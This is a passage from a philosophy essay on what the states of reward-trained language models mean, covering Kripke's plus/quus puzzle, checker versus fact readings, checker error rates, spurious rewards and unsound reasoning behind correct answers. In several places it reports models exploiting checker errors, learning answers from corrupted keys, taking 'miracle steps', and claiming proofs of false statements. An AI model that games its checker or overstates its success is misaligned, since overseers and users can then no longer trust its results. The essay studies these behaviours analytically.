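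The same challenge applies to rewards. Any set of sums a model has been rewarded for contains a largest number, and we can define a version of quus that matches addition up to that number and differs above it. More training can raise that number, but some version of quus will still fit all the rewards. The same is true of multiplication. Thousands of rewarded products rule out addition and exponentiation, but they leave infinitely many functions that differ from multiplication only on questions that weren't in the training.

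Kripke's sceptic goes on to conclude that nobody ever means anything by any word. Elugardo, reviewing Anandi Hattiangadi's *Oughts and Thoughts* (2007), reports her reply that this conclusion is incoherent, since it can't entail anything unless it has content itself. If she is right, there must be some facts about meaning, but that doesn't help us decide whether a particular network's state is about plus or quus. *Machines of Meaning* (2024), which also raises the puzzle for language models, looks for a solution in the norms of language and holds that these norms rest on meaning. But we can't take those norms for granted when we are trying to find out whether a trained network's states mean anything.

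A more promising reply appeals to dispositions, meaning what the model would do if asked. If it would write 125 for 68 + 57, then it isn't following the version of quus that differs from plus starting at 57. Researchers can test these dispositions more thoroughly in a model than in a person, because they can freeze a copy and give it as many new sums as they like. Barman and colleagues object that we could still ask how anyone knows the disposition is for plus. This question is about our knowledge, and a defender can answer that the model has one disposition or the other whether or not we can find out which.

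Mistakes are harder for the defender to explain. Barman and colleagues found that models were close to perfect on sums of the lengths they were trained on, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. If a model's dispositions fix what it means, then it means a function that matches addition up to a certain length and gives nonsense after that, so all its answers, even those to long sums, are correct by its own standard.

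Success semantics offers a better version of the reply, because it judges an answer by what would succeed. A wrong answer to a long sum would fail the check even if the model were certain to give it. This also bears on Kripke's own solution, in which a community's continuing practice of correction makes an answer right or wrong. Barman and colleagues doubt that this practice helps a model at test time, since a benchmark only records past judgements about fixed cases. An answer key has the same limitation, but Lean's kernel can check new sums. However, this version of the reply relies on hypothetical checks, and even the kernel runs on a computer with finite memory. The sceptic can therefore define quus to differ from addition only on sums too large for the kernel to check.

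Others appeal to simplicity, since quus has an extra clause and we normally prefer the simpler of two hypotheses that fit the evidence. Kripke replied that simplicity can help us choose between hypotheses only if there is a fact for them to describe, and the sceptic denies that there is one. David Lewis gave simplicity a larger role by proposing that some candidate meanings are more natural than others and that naturalness helps to determine what people mean. This would favour plus over quus for models and people alike, but it also adds naturalness to success semantics, which was supposed to get content from success.

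A rule that is simple for us may also not be simple for a network. Training favours solutions that the network can easily implement, and a rule that works up to the trained length might be easier to implement than one that works for any length. Barman and colleagues tried six published methods for pushing models towards the general rule. Many extended the range of correct answers, some by a lot, but none removed the collapse.

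The remaining reply is based on the mechanism the network runs. Suppose the network adds one column at a time, as children learn to. For 68 + 57, it adds 8 and 7, writes 5, carries 1, and then adds 6, 5 and 1 to get 12. To compute quus, it would need an extra step that compares the numbers with 57. If researchers looked inside the network and found no such step, they would have good grounds for saying it doesn't compute quus. They could also identify mistakes without a checker, since losing a carried 1 is a mistake by the procedure's own standard.

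This reply is stronger for column addition than the number of possible sums suggests, because a single column has only 200 cases: 10 × 10 pairs of digits, each with or without a carried 1. Training could reward all of them. The sceptic then has to find the rival rule in the instruction to repeat. "Continue until there are no columns left" and "continue until there are no columns left, or until the thousandth column" agree on every sum of fewer than a thousand digits. Following the second instruction requires something that counts columns, so the mechanism can rule it out as well.

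But a real network has limits that work like a counter, because it can process only so much text and may fail to match each digit to its column. Barman and colleagues expect a system that has learned a rule to worsen gradually as memory and precision run short, and they take the sudden collapse as a sign that these models have not learned it. The collapse is weaker evidence than they suggest, because they also report that success on longer sums depends strongly on how the network represents the positions of digits. A sound adding procedure could therefore fail abruptly because it received the digits in the wrong places.

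The mechanism alone doesn't determine whether such a limit is part of the rule or only an obstacle to following it. For people we treat it as an obstacle, since nobody thinks a person means something other than addition because they would die before finishing a long enough sum. It is reasonable to do the same for a network that uses one procedure for every column. But a network with separate tricks for different ranges of numbers has no single procedure for the limit to interrupt, so we would have much less reason to say its states are about addition.

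## Whether the rewarded content is the mathematical fact or the checker's approval

Suppose researchers looked inside a network and found a single procedure for multiplication, which it applies to any two numbers short enough for it to process. That would be a strong reply to Kripke's sceptic, but the rewarded content could still be the checker's approval, because the network might multiply only as a way of working out what the checker will accept. We would still say that a child who learns long division only to please a teacher has beliefs about numbers, but partly because the child also uses numbers to share out sweets and count change.

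### The argument for the checker reading

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Whether training rewards an output depends only on the checker's verdict.
2. The content of a rewarded state is whatever explains why the outputs it leads to earn rewards.
3. So the content of the state behind "408" is that the checker will accept "408".

The first premise follows from how the training works, since the algorithm gets information about whether an answer is correct only from the checker's verdict. If someone changes the key's entry for 17 × 24 from 408 to 406, "406" earns the reward. Nobody can change the product while keeping the key the same, so we never see the product affect the reward by itself.

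The second premise is success semantics with reward in the place of success. Acceptance guarantees the reward, and correctness doesn't.

A thought experiment about a brain in a vat supports the same conclusion. One version of success semantics applies the reinforcement account of desire to an agent's simplest urges, such as an infant's liking for the taste of cherries, so that what satisfies these urges is an experience of the infant's own. The infant's simplest representations then get their content from the conditions under which acting on them satisfies such urges. Now suppose that someone puts the brain in a vat and connects it to a program that responds to its motor commands with exactly the experiences it would have had before. Reaching still brings the taste of cherries, although there are no cherries within reach. On this theory, features of the program now determine whether the brain's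 simplest representations are correct.

A model in training seems to be in the same position. It produces outputs, a program returns rewards, and training conveys only the connection between the two. The reward stands in for the taste, though the model needn't experience anything. If the brain's states are about the program that feeds it, the model's states should be about the checker.

But in the theory, this claim applies only to the simplest representations. An agent can also come to represent what causes its experiences and whether several of them have the same cause, which lets it represent the difference between real cherries and perfect imitations. A language model is trained on text about teachers, marking schemes and misprints before it receives its first reward, so it may be able to represent the difference between a correct answer and an accepted one.

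It also matters how the checker works. An answer key stores answers without multiplying anything, but the Lean kernel accepts `17 * 24 = 408` because it computes both sides. If a model's states were about the feature of the kernel that makes 408 acceptable, they would be about a process that multiplies, which is much closer to the fact reading than "the checker will say yes" suggests.

### Which link in the chain the state is about

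A reward comes at the end of a chain. 17 × 24 is 408, somebody works this out and enters 408 in the answer key, the model writes 408, the comparison program finds a match and returns a 1, and the training algorithm reads the 1 from memory. Under the second premise, we look for whatever explains the reward, but every link in the chain helps explain it. Philosophers discuss the same problem using a frog that snaps at passing flies, since its state could be about the fly or about the pattern of light on its retina.

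The verdict matches the reward even when the answer key is wrong, which is the obvious reason to treat the verdict as the rewarded content. But the 1 stored in memory matches the reward even more closely, because a hardware fault could lose the verdict after the checker returns it. If the closest match determines the content, the model's state is about a memory location in a data centre, which few defenders of the checker reading would accept. If something else determines it, they need to say what that is and why it favours the verdict.

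An explanation of the rewards also has to cover how the model's answers came to match the key. The model can't see the key when it answers, and the fact that the checker accepted each answer doesn't explain why thousands of them matched. They matched because the model multiplies and whoever compiled the key multiplied too. The product is no more a cause here than it was when the tiler ordered tiles, but the explanation has to mention multiplication because that is what the two processes have in common.

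Inferring from the first premise alone that the model can't track mathematical truth would repeat the redescription fallacy about models trained to predict words. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare such models with the products of evolution, which favoured humans who passed on their genes but still produced creatures that track the truth in some domains. So the argument depends on the second premise.

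That premise looks weaker once we ask what the parts of a belief contribute. The multiplication concept got its content from the operation that earns rewards across many questions. On the checker reading, the concept would instead stand for the function that takes each pair of numbers to its entry in the answer key. This function differs from multiplication only where the key is wrong or has no entry. If the key has one misprint, the function is multiplication with a single exception, similar to quus. For a product that no key lists, the checker reading gives no truth condition unless we bring in what some checker would have said.

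Many models are also tested by checkers that have little in common. A model's products might be marked against a key during one stage of training and proved in Lean during another, and after training its users might rely on them to order tiles. Keys have misprints, comparison programs misread notation, and Lean runs out of time. No single checker's approval explains success in all these settings, but the correct product does. This is the simultaneous-equations method again, with checkers in place of the tiler's jobs.

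A defender of the checker reading can reply that the state is about whatever checker is present. But this doesn't explain why the same answer satisfies such different checkers, which it does because 408 is the product. The reply has some force for a model like R1-Zero, whose mathematical rewards all came from one kind of check. The argument from varied checkers therefore depends on the model's training history, and it gives little support to the mathematical reading when there was only one checker.

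### Whether training can make truth the standard

We could also ask what people built the checkers for. A fuel gauge gets its standard of correctness from its makers, and people compile answer keys to record right answers. The entry 406 is a misprint only because the key is supposed to list the product. We need to know whether the model inherits this standard from the key.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, argue that training can give a model a standard of this kind. On their view, truth is the standard of correctness for belief, so a false belief is defective simply because it is false. By contrast, nothing is wrong with falsely imagining that you are head chef at a French restaurant. The states of a model that has only learned to predict text have a different standard. They succeed if they help the model predict the next word, and a simple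 but inaccurate picture of the world might help more than an accurate one. So none of these states are beliefs, even if some of them represent the world.

According to Hofweber and colleagues, fine-tuning can give a model's states the function of contributing to truthful answers if people rate the answers partly for truthfulness and training adjusts the model towards higher ratings. A false state is then defective by the model's own standard, not only by ours. They also think that training on text might be enough if someone had selected the text for being true, but not if it merely happened to be true.

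They add that perhaps human feedback connects a model only to what the raters believe, and not to the truth. This caveat amounts to the checker reading. The same worry applies to an answer key, which may connect the model only to the answers it lists.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that training feedback can make an AI's internal states refer to things in the world. On their account, a state refers to something if it meets two conditions. It must carry information about the thing, even if only indirectly, as most people's thoughts about enriched uranium do. It must also have the function of carrying that information, which it gets from its history. Hearts, for example, have the function of pumping blood because past hearts helped their owners survive by pumping it.

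Their example is a model whose answers judges compare in pairs, preferring whichever contains more truth and fewer falsehoods. Training then raises the probability of the preferred answers. Some of the model's internal states carry information about the world, and training strengthens them because that information improves the answers. Carrying the information becomes their function, so a state that gets something wrong misrepresents the world, just as a heart that stops pumping malfunctions. This holds even if the model is unreliable.

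Verified reward fits the example well, with the answer key in place of the judges and mathematical correctness in place of the one thing they care about. The first condition is hard to apply to arithmetic, because information usually travels along causal routes and numbers don't cause anything. We can set this problem aside for now, because the key's entries vary with the products from question to question.

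They also discuss an objection from Grindrod, who finds it odd that a fairly marginal stage of training should determine whether a model has content, when that stage isn't what makes models impressive. They reply that having content and being impressive are separate matters. Simple organisms have states with content, and a system could be impressive without having any such states.

Their reliance on history has a harder consequence. They imagine a network whose random starting values happen to be exactly those of a fully trained model. They hold that its states have no content, because nothing in its past makes any of its outputs count as mistakes. Two models could also have identical values even though one trained on an answer key that somebody worked out by multiplying, and the other on a key that somebody filled with random numbers that all happened to be right. It seems to follow that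 only the first model's states are about products, although both models earned the same rewards and would give the same answer to every question.

Anyone who thinks the checker's purpose settles the model's content should be ready to accept that the two models have different beliefs. That is much harder to accept for someone who starts from Ramsey's example of the chicken, whose belief we could identify from when its behaviour is useful. The two models' actions succeed in the same circumstances, so on this view their beliefs should be the same.

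### Where the verdict and the fact come apart

The two readings differ only where the checker is wrong or gives no verdict, so we should look at how checkers fail. The table gives the truth value of the model's state on each reading, assuming the model reached its output by its usual methods.

| Checker's fault | Model's output | Verdict | Fact reading | Checker reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key lists 406 for 17 × 24 | 408 | Rejected | True | False |
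| Key lists 406 for 17 × 24 | 406 | Accepted | False | True |
| Program doesn't match 0.5 with 1/2 | 0.5 | Rejected | True | False |
| Lean statement misstates the problem | Valid proof of the misstatement | Accepted | True of the formal statement | True |

Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), shows that such faults are common. Programs that compare answers by fixed rules mostly err by rejecting correct answers. On MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems, one such program rejected 10.4% of the correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. In an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct, usually differing from the reference in language, formatting or notation. Results also depend heavily on how a developer configures the program. Four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten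 answers, all mathematically identical to the reference.

A check against an answer key can reject a correct answer. When one group collected a model's supposedly wrong answers to build a deliberately faulty key, 16.4% of them were correct and had been marked wrong because the original key was incomplete or the comparison had failed.

Gupta and Joshi describe the effect on training with a simple formula. Let *a* be the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts and *b* the share of right answers that it rejects. A right answer then earns 1 − *b* on average and a wrong one earns *a*, so the difference that training can work with is

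*J* = 1 − *a* − *b*.

For the checker that rejected 10.4% of correct answers, *J* is about 0.9. In theory, as long as *J* is above zero and the errors fall at random, the model still learns to give right answers, only more slowly. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, which lowers *J* to 0.2. Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But a Llama model from Meta collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were reversed, so a *J* above zero doesn't guarantee that a model learns in practice.

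Whether a model can predict the errors matters here. If misprints are random, no feature of a new question predicts them, so multiplying remains the best way to earn rewards. On the checker reading, the state behind "408" is still false whenever there is a misprint. That is an odd standard, since training could never have made the state sensitive to misprints on new questions. The fact reading treats misprints as bad luck, which seems the better description.

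Predictable errors are different. Gupta and Joshi mention a checker that accepts an answer one away from the right one whenever the right one is 10,000 or more, so it would accept 10,202 for 101 × 101. If reward fixes content, a model trained with this checker would have a concept of multiplication that tolerates an error of one in large answers. That would be a real case of the kind Kripke's sceptic only imagined. I doubt that many people would accept that a bug in a marking program could change what a model means by "×", and those who reject this should give up the idea that success is simply reward. Some errors favour wrong answers rather than just tolerating them. If a model can learn to trigger such errors, its true performance tends to stall or collapse while its rewards rise, and it is then natural to take the rewarded content to be the checker's approval.

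The mismatch between 0.5 and 1/2 suggests that we needn't choose a single reading for the whole model. A model that starts writing its answers as fractions after losing rewards for decimals has learned something about the checker. The state that governs how it writes the answer could well be about what the checker accepts, while the state it carries through the calculation is about the number, which is the same in either format. Some states may be about neither. Coelho Mollo and Millière, reflecting on their paper after its publication in 2026, allow that a model's contents may be "alien", because the model may track features that matter for reward without dividing up the world as people do.

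Misstated theorems raise a different problem, because the checker makes no mistake. Suppose that someone wants to say in Lean that there is no largest prime, and writes this:

```
theorem no_largest_prime (n : Nat) :
    ∃ p, p > n → Nat.Prime p
```

The symbol `∃` means "there is" and the arrow means "if … then". In words, for every number *n* there is a number *p* such that, if *p* is greater than *n*, then *p* is prime. But we can choose 0 for *p*. Zero is never greater than *n*, so the "if" part is false, which makes the whole conditional true. The kernel rightly accepts this proof, even though it has nothing to do with primes. The statement should have had "and" in place of the arrow.

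Gupta and Joshi report an audit of five formal mathematics benchmarks that produced 4,833 findings, 398 of them confirmed by mechanical proof. Some statements were empty in the way our example is, which inflated scores, while others had no proof, which lowered them. Translating a model's own answers into formal statements before proving them has a similar weakness. One system that does this reached a precision of 84.5%, so roughly one in six accepted answers was wrong.

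Here the verdict and the formal fact agree, so the case can't help us choose between the fact reading and the checker reading. But it does require anyone who holds the fact reading to specify which fact they mean. A model that receives only the formal statement is in the same position as AlphaProof when it is given a bad translation, and its states are at best about the formal claim. If a model starts from the English problem and writes the faulty statement itself, its earlier states may well have been about primes, in which case the reward was for something else.

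### Whether correctness did the selecting

On a historical account, a state gets the function of tracking products only if training strengthened it because it tracked them. Whether this happened is partly an empirical question, which researchers can investigate by removing correctness from the reward and measuring how much of the improvement remains.

*Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (Xin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares three rewards for GRPO. The first was the usual reward for matching the key. The second gave a 1 to any answer in a proper mathematical format, right or wrong. The third added a length bonus, which was highest when a response took up half of the maximum length and fell as responses got shorter or longer. A response in the wrong format could never earn a positive reward. The scores below are percentages averaged over three competition benchmarks, after training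 on about 17,000 problems.

| Model | Before training | Correctness | Format only | Format and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 53.0 | 51.6 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 64.5 | 62.6 | 62.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (a variant with extra mathematical training) | 18.7 | 38.7 | 30.4 | 35.7 |
| Mistral-7B (a mathematical variant) | 23.6 | 32.9 | 27.7 | 31.8 |

Rewarding format and length even improved the smaller Qwen model more than rewarding correctness did, but that lead means little because more than half of it comes from two extra problems on a 30-problem contest. It is more interesting that rewarding format alone, regardless of whether answers were right, produced about nine-tenths as much improvement as rewarding correctness. Xin and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly activates abilities the model already had from its earlier training.

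For Llama and Mistral, however, rewarding format alone produced only about 60% and 45% of the improvement, so rewarding correctness reinforced something in those models that rewarding format could not. Nearly all the gain from the format reward also came in the first 15 steps, and the score then stayed flat through step 100. That reward therefore can't account for gains as large as R1-Zero's, which came over a far longer run.

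*Spurious Rewards* (2025) reports an experiment with random rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, these raised a model's score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for rewards based on correct answers. Random rewards can't select a state for tracking products, because they have no connection with them.

Later work has made this look less mysterious. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment on MATH-500. Random rewards and rewards for wrong answers both clearly helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but they did little for a Llama model or harmed it. Much of Qwen's gain seems to be recovery, because the base model does worse when questions come in the experiment's chat template, and training mostly brought it back to the level it reaches without the template. The paper takes this as a sign that the model was recalling problems it had already seen.

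Two other papers offer explanations of how random rewards can improve a model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that, when the algorithm limits the size of each update, random rewards mainly change how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next words. This can't be the whole explanation of Xin and colleagues' results, because their smaller Qwen model still reached 55.0 with the limit switched off. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced the maths problems with strings of random text. The outcome after 500 steps depended sharply on whether the instruction to solve a maths problem came before the string. On this account, the prompt brings out useful behaviour, and some random updates happen to reinforce it.

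These results are evidence against the view that rewarding correct answers first gives a model states about numbers. Where a random reward does nearly as well, the model already had the relevant states, and we have to look to the text it learned from to explain them. Coelho Mollo and Millière have a more tentative argument about states learned this way. A network trained only to predict moves in the board game Othello developed internal states that track the board, because tracking it was a good way to predict the next move. When researchers altered those states, the predicted moves changed to match. Arithmetic also follows strict rules, and multiplying is a good way to predict what comes after "17 × 24 =". But the state could also be read as being about what people write after that string, just as a rewarded state could be read as being about the checker's approval.

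Training on wrong keys is more informative, because the checker then rewards mathematically false answers. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced a share of the correct answers in the key with the model's own most common wrong answer. With up to 30% of the key corrupted, scores on test questions stayed close to those from clean training in most settings. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics with as much as 70% of the key corrupted. Llama models got worse on test questions once half of the key was corrupted, but their rewards in mathematics training were almost the same at every level of corruption, which means that they had learned to give the wrong answers.

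The evidence doesn't establish that the Qwen models aimed for the true answer and the Llama models for the key's answer. Xin and colleagues found that a reward that ignores correctness works almost as well as the real one for a Qwen model, so a corrupt key may have helped mainly by rewarding tidy answers. If a Llama model writes 406 because the key lists 406, it may have a true belief about the key or a false belief about the product, and its answers to the training questions would be the same either way.

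### What a model answers when it knows the key is wrong

To tell these descriptions apart, we need a model that knows the answer key is wrong. Suppose researchers take a model that multiplies well and tell it that the key for the next set of questions lists 406 for 17 × 24 and that nobody will correct the key. They then bring up the same product in different settings.

The model's answer to the graded question is not much use for working out what the model believes. A student who wants the mark and knows about the misprint might write 406 while believing that the product is 408. A model that writes 406 may be doing the same, so its answer is evidence of what it aims for. This is an old difficulty for success semantics, since we can't infer a belief from an action without knowing the desire behind it.

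The researchers should therefore also ask an ungraded question, such as how many tiles will cover a floor 17 tiles wide and 24 long. If the state behind the model's multiplication is about this key's approval, learning of the misprint should change that state and every answer that depends on it, including the tile count. If the state is about the product, the tile count should stay the same. A model that says the key lists 406 but still answers 408 to the tile question has one state about the key and another that isn't about the key.

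Looking inside the model would strengthen the test. Herrmann and Levinstein recommend this because people's beliefs are usually measured by offering them bets, and a model can't spend its winnings. They want a belief-like state to be accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects, and used by the model in deciding what to write. Researchers could find the activity that carries 408 from one line of a calculation to the next and see whether it persists after the model is told about the key. They could then alter that activity and see whether the model gives a different number of tiles while its report about the key stays the same.

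Someone who favours the checker reading could say that the state is about what most checkers accept, so one bad key makes no difference. To test this, the researchers could tell the model that every key, calculator and proof assistant now gives 406. If the model still expects 406 tiles to leave two gaps in the floor, the state is not about what checkers accept.

But a model that passes has probably learned its multiplication from text, so the result may not show much about what verified reward contributed. To isolate the reward, researchers could invent an operation, ⊙, that appears in no text and that no question defines. The model would learn it only from rewards, based on a key in which every entry but one is the product plus one. For example, 3 ⊙ 5 would be 16, but the exception might be 4 ⊙ 6 = 27, where the pattern requires 25. Nothing outside the key fixes what ⊙ means, so on the checker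 reading the answer is 27. If the model learned to write 27 for the reward but used 25 in longer ungraded calculations, it would be treating 27 as an error in the key. Its state would then have a standard that came from the rewards but counted one of the rewarded answers as wrong.

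## What the intermediate steps mean when only the final answer is rewarded

The test with the invented operation relied on calculations that no checker reads. Checkers also skip most of what a reasoning model writes. On the way to 408, the model might write "17 × 24 = 17 × 20 + 17 × 4 = 340 + 68", and the comparison program will ignore the whole line. So even if rewards settle what the final "408" is about, they may not settle what "340 + 68" is about.

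To anyone who knows the notation, the line means that 17 × 24 equals 340 + 68, but that doesn't show that the model is claiming it. An actor who says on stage that he is the king of Denmark isn't claiming to be a king. It depends on how the model uses the line. It could be a claim, which is true if the sum equals the product and false if it doesn't. It could be an instruction that puts 340 and 68 where the next stage of the calculation can use them, like a carried 1 in a column sum, in which case it is useful or useless rather than true or false. Or it could be idle text, which the model writes because worked solutions usually contain such lines, while the answer comes from somewhere else.

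Researchers can get some evidence about this by changing a step. For example, they could stop the model after "340 + 68", replace the 68 with 86 and let it continue. If it writes 426, it is adding the numbers on the page, as the instruction view predicts. If it writes "wait, 17 × 4 is 68" and goes back, it is checking the line against something, as people do with claims. If it writes 408 and never mentions the change, the line probably didn't affect the answer, although the model could also have corrected it silently. Different steps may well give different results, and some, such as "let's try small cases first", could only be instructions.

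### A false rule that earns full marks

A model might simplify fractions by striking out a digit that appears in both the numerator and the denominator. For 16/64, it would strike out the 6s and write 1/4, which is correct.

| Fraction | After striking out the shared digit | Correct value | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/64 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 19/95 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1 |
| 26/65 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1 |
| 49/98 | 4/8 | 1/2 | 1 |
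| 13/35 | 1/5 | 13/35 | 0 |

If the training questions include only the first four fractions, the model gets full marks for using a false rule. GRPO, the algorithm that trained R1-Zero, could even reinforce this rule over the correct one, because striking out a digit is easier than finding a common factor. Suppose that 6 of 16 attempts at 19/95 strike out the 9s and get 1/5. The other 10 look for a common factor, and 2 of them get the wrong answer. Each of the 14 right attempts has an advantage of about +0.38, and each of the 2 wrong ones about −2.65. The 10 attempts that look for a common factor therefore average about −0.23, and the update moves the model towards striking out digits.

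A wider set of questions exposes the rule. Write the fraction as (10*a* + *b*)/(10*b* + *c*), where *b* is the digit to strike out. What remains is *a*/*c*, and the two fractions are equal exactly when

10*ab* = *c*(9*a* + *b*).

For 16/64, both sides equal 60. For 13/35, the left side is 30 and the right side is 60. Of the 360 fractions of this shape that are less than 1 and contain no zeros, the equation holds only for the four in the table. A model that struck out digits in all 360 would lose the reward on 356 of them.

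This is why success semantics can't assign content to one step at a time. If success on a single occasion were enough for truth, the step that turned 16/64 into 1/4 would be true, and so would the rule behind it. Papineau's answer to the tiler's lucky mistakes, that truth conditions belong to types of belief, works here too. The rule's truth condition is the one condition that would guarantee success every time the model strikes out a digit, namely that doing so never changes a fraction's value. That condition doesn't hold, so the rule is false even when it leads to a right answer.

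The result depends on how we sort steps into types. Turning 130/350 into 13/35 also means striking out a shared digit, but striking out a final zero is always valid because it divides both numbers by ten. It is the same type of step as striking out other shared digits if one mechanism in the network detects any repeated digit, but not if the network handles final zeros separately. If a model has only ever met the four lucky fractions, its rewards fit equally well with the false rule that shared digits can always be struck out and the true rule that they can be struck out in those four fractions. This is the choice between plus and quus again, and the model's answer to 13/35 would be the first evidence of which rule it follows.

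### Whether unchecked steps have any content

The wider set of questions worked because striking out a digit determined the final answer. A sceptic can argue that steps in general get no such help from the reward:

1. A step has a truth condition only if its truth makes a difference to whether the model succeeds.
2. The model succeeds when it earns the reward.
3. The reward depends only on the final answer.
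4. So the truth of a step makes no difference to success, and steps have no truth conditions.

We can grant the premises, since we have to stipulate the second to apply the theory to a model at all, but the conclusion still doesn't follow. Premise 3 implies that a step makes no further difference once the final answer is fixed, but the answer often depends on the step. The tiler's customer also looks only at the floor and never at the multiplication, but a tiler who multiplies badly can run out of tiles.

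This dependence is informative because a model uses the same step in different problems. Suppose it writes "17 × 24 = 406" in the middle of a longer problem. If the question is whether the product is even, or what it is to the nearest ten, the model still earns the reward. It loses the reward if the question asks for 17 × 24 + 5, because it answers 411 instead of 413, or for the remainder on division by 7, because it answers 0 instead of 2. Each question is one of Papineau's simultaneous equations, and together the rewards leave little room for the step to be about anything other than the product, even though no program reads the step.

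The reply works only for steps that affect the answer and recur in problems where a mistake would show. The mistakes that models get away with show how much this leaves out. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, trained a small Qwen model with answer-only rewards and had four annotators examine solutions that reached the right answer by bad reasoning. They found six kinds of mistake. The last column below, which is not theirs, gives a question that would catch each one.

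| What the model did | Cases | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored a condition, such as dividing by *x* without checking that *x* isn't 0 | 34 | An equation with 0 as a solution |
| Relied on a numerical coincidence, such as striking out the 6s in 16/64 | 22 | Almost any other fraction |
| Tested a few cases and concluded that the rule always holds | 21 | A pattern that fails later |
| Produced the right value with no derivation (a "miracle step") | 21 | A problem whose answer it can't recall |
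| Assumed a convenient case, such as an equilateral triangle | 18 | A problem whose best case is lopsided |
| Made an error that didn't matter, such as finding −5 instead of 5 when the question asked for the absolute value | 15 | A question that asks for the number itself |

Each mistake on the list would give a wrong answer to some question, so training could correct it. But developers have to include those questions, and contest problems are often ones where certain shortcuts work. For example, if *x* and *y* are non-negative and add up to 2, assuming that *x* = *y* gives the correct largest value of *xy*, which is 1. For the largest value of *x*² + *y*², the same assumption gives 2, but the correct answer is 4, when one number is 2 and the other is 0. If most problems resemble the first, training rewards the assumption, and adding more problems from the same source doesn't help. Training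 can similarly reward generalizing from small cases, because exam questions seldom include exceptions like *n*² + *n* + 41, which is prime for every integer *n* from 0 to 39 but equals 41 × 41 at *n* = 40.

Rewarding only final answers can teach a model which inferences are reliable, meaning that they rarely lead from truths to a falsehood on the kinds of problems it is trained on. This is weaker than teaching it which inferences are valid, since a valid inference never leads from truths to a falsehood. When a model writes "so this holds for all *n*", the rewards constrain whether the claim is true much more than whether it follows from the earlier steps.

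Even this weaker constraint doesn't apply to some steps, such as statements that are always true in training. Exam questions have answers and contests ask for proofs of true statements, so a model never loses reward for assuming that a problem is sound. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a report on the MathArena evaluation platform, describes a test in which this assumption fails. Researchers altered claims from recent mathematics papers to make them false, then asked models to prove them. A model passed if it noticed that the claim was false or admitted that it had no proof. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed 37.7% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 only 4.5%, while the newer GPT-5.5 reached 71.7%. When a model says it has proved nearly everything, its "this completes the proof" is less a claim about the proof than a way to end the text.

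The other group is idle text, meaning steps that could be changed without ever changing an answer. No set of questions can constrain what these steps mean. This isn't a defect of success semantics, because no theory of this kind counts a step that guides nothing as a belief. Readers still give these steps a meaning, which may mislead them about how the model got its answer.

### How often right answers come from bad reasoning

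Bad reasoning behind right answers is common enough to matter. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 146 competition problems with definite answers and gave them to two models trained with answer rewards, DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience judged the solutions over three rounds, with a different reviewer each time. The models got 117 answers right (80.1%). The reviewers accepted the reasoning behind 58 of these, just under half. They accepted the reasoning behind none of the 13 right answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

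One unjustified step was enough to fail a solution, so the figures are a poor measure of how many steps were false. A solution with nineteen good steps and one gap counts as unsound, even if all its numbers are right. But the figures are a fair measure of validity, which answer rewards teach least well. The IMO result suggests that the shortfall in validity is worst on problems where guessing the answer is easier than proving it.

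Stronger models make fewer such mistakes. Mang and colleagues chose 32 questions on which their small model had reached the right answer only by bad reasoning, and gave them to leading models of 2025. GPT-5 reasoned badly in 4 of its 29 right answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 8 of 27, Claude Sonnet 4 in 11 of 26 and o4-mini in 12 of 25. We can infer little from these rates about how often the models reason badly on ordinary questions, because the researchers picked questions that invite shortcuts.

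An error in a trace also needn't mean that the model lacks an argument. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 traces that contained a reasoning error but ended in a correct answer. Only two lacked a valid argument for the answer. The model repaired some of the other errors itself, and raters disagreed most about how to count such exploratory reasoning. A model that tries an approach and drops it when it fails has written something false without relying on it. In one of the two bad cases, the model had to determine whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a certain parameter. Its answer was right for a reason it had not given, so even a perfect answer key would not have revealed the error.

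Questions that ask for a proof directly test the difference between reliable and valid reasoning, because the reasoning is the answer. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2025) tested 11 reasoning models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), starting within hours of the problems' release. Each model tried every problem four times. Four experts, all former national IMO team members or finalists in team selection, graded the proofs. Two of them graded each problem out of 7 points, for a maximum total of 42.

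The best model, an updated version of R1, averaged 12.6 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3, and seven of the eleven models, including the original R1, scored 2.0 or less. On contests that ask only for a number, such as the AIME, models of that period were already competing with the best human entrants. USAMO problems are harder and also require proofs, so the need for proof doesn't fully explain the gap. But the models made the kinds of mistakes that rewarding only the final answer doesn't penalize. They checked small cases and then asserted the general rule without proving it, and o3-mini often called an essential step trivial and skipped it. The models claimed success in nearly every attempt, whereas human contestants usually know when they have failed.

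One mistake came directly from the reward. Training for answers teaches models to box a final answer, and many did so here although most of the problems didn't ask for it. On a problem that asked for all numbers with a certain property, QwQ correctly found that the even numbers have it, then got confused about what to report and boxed only the number 2.

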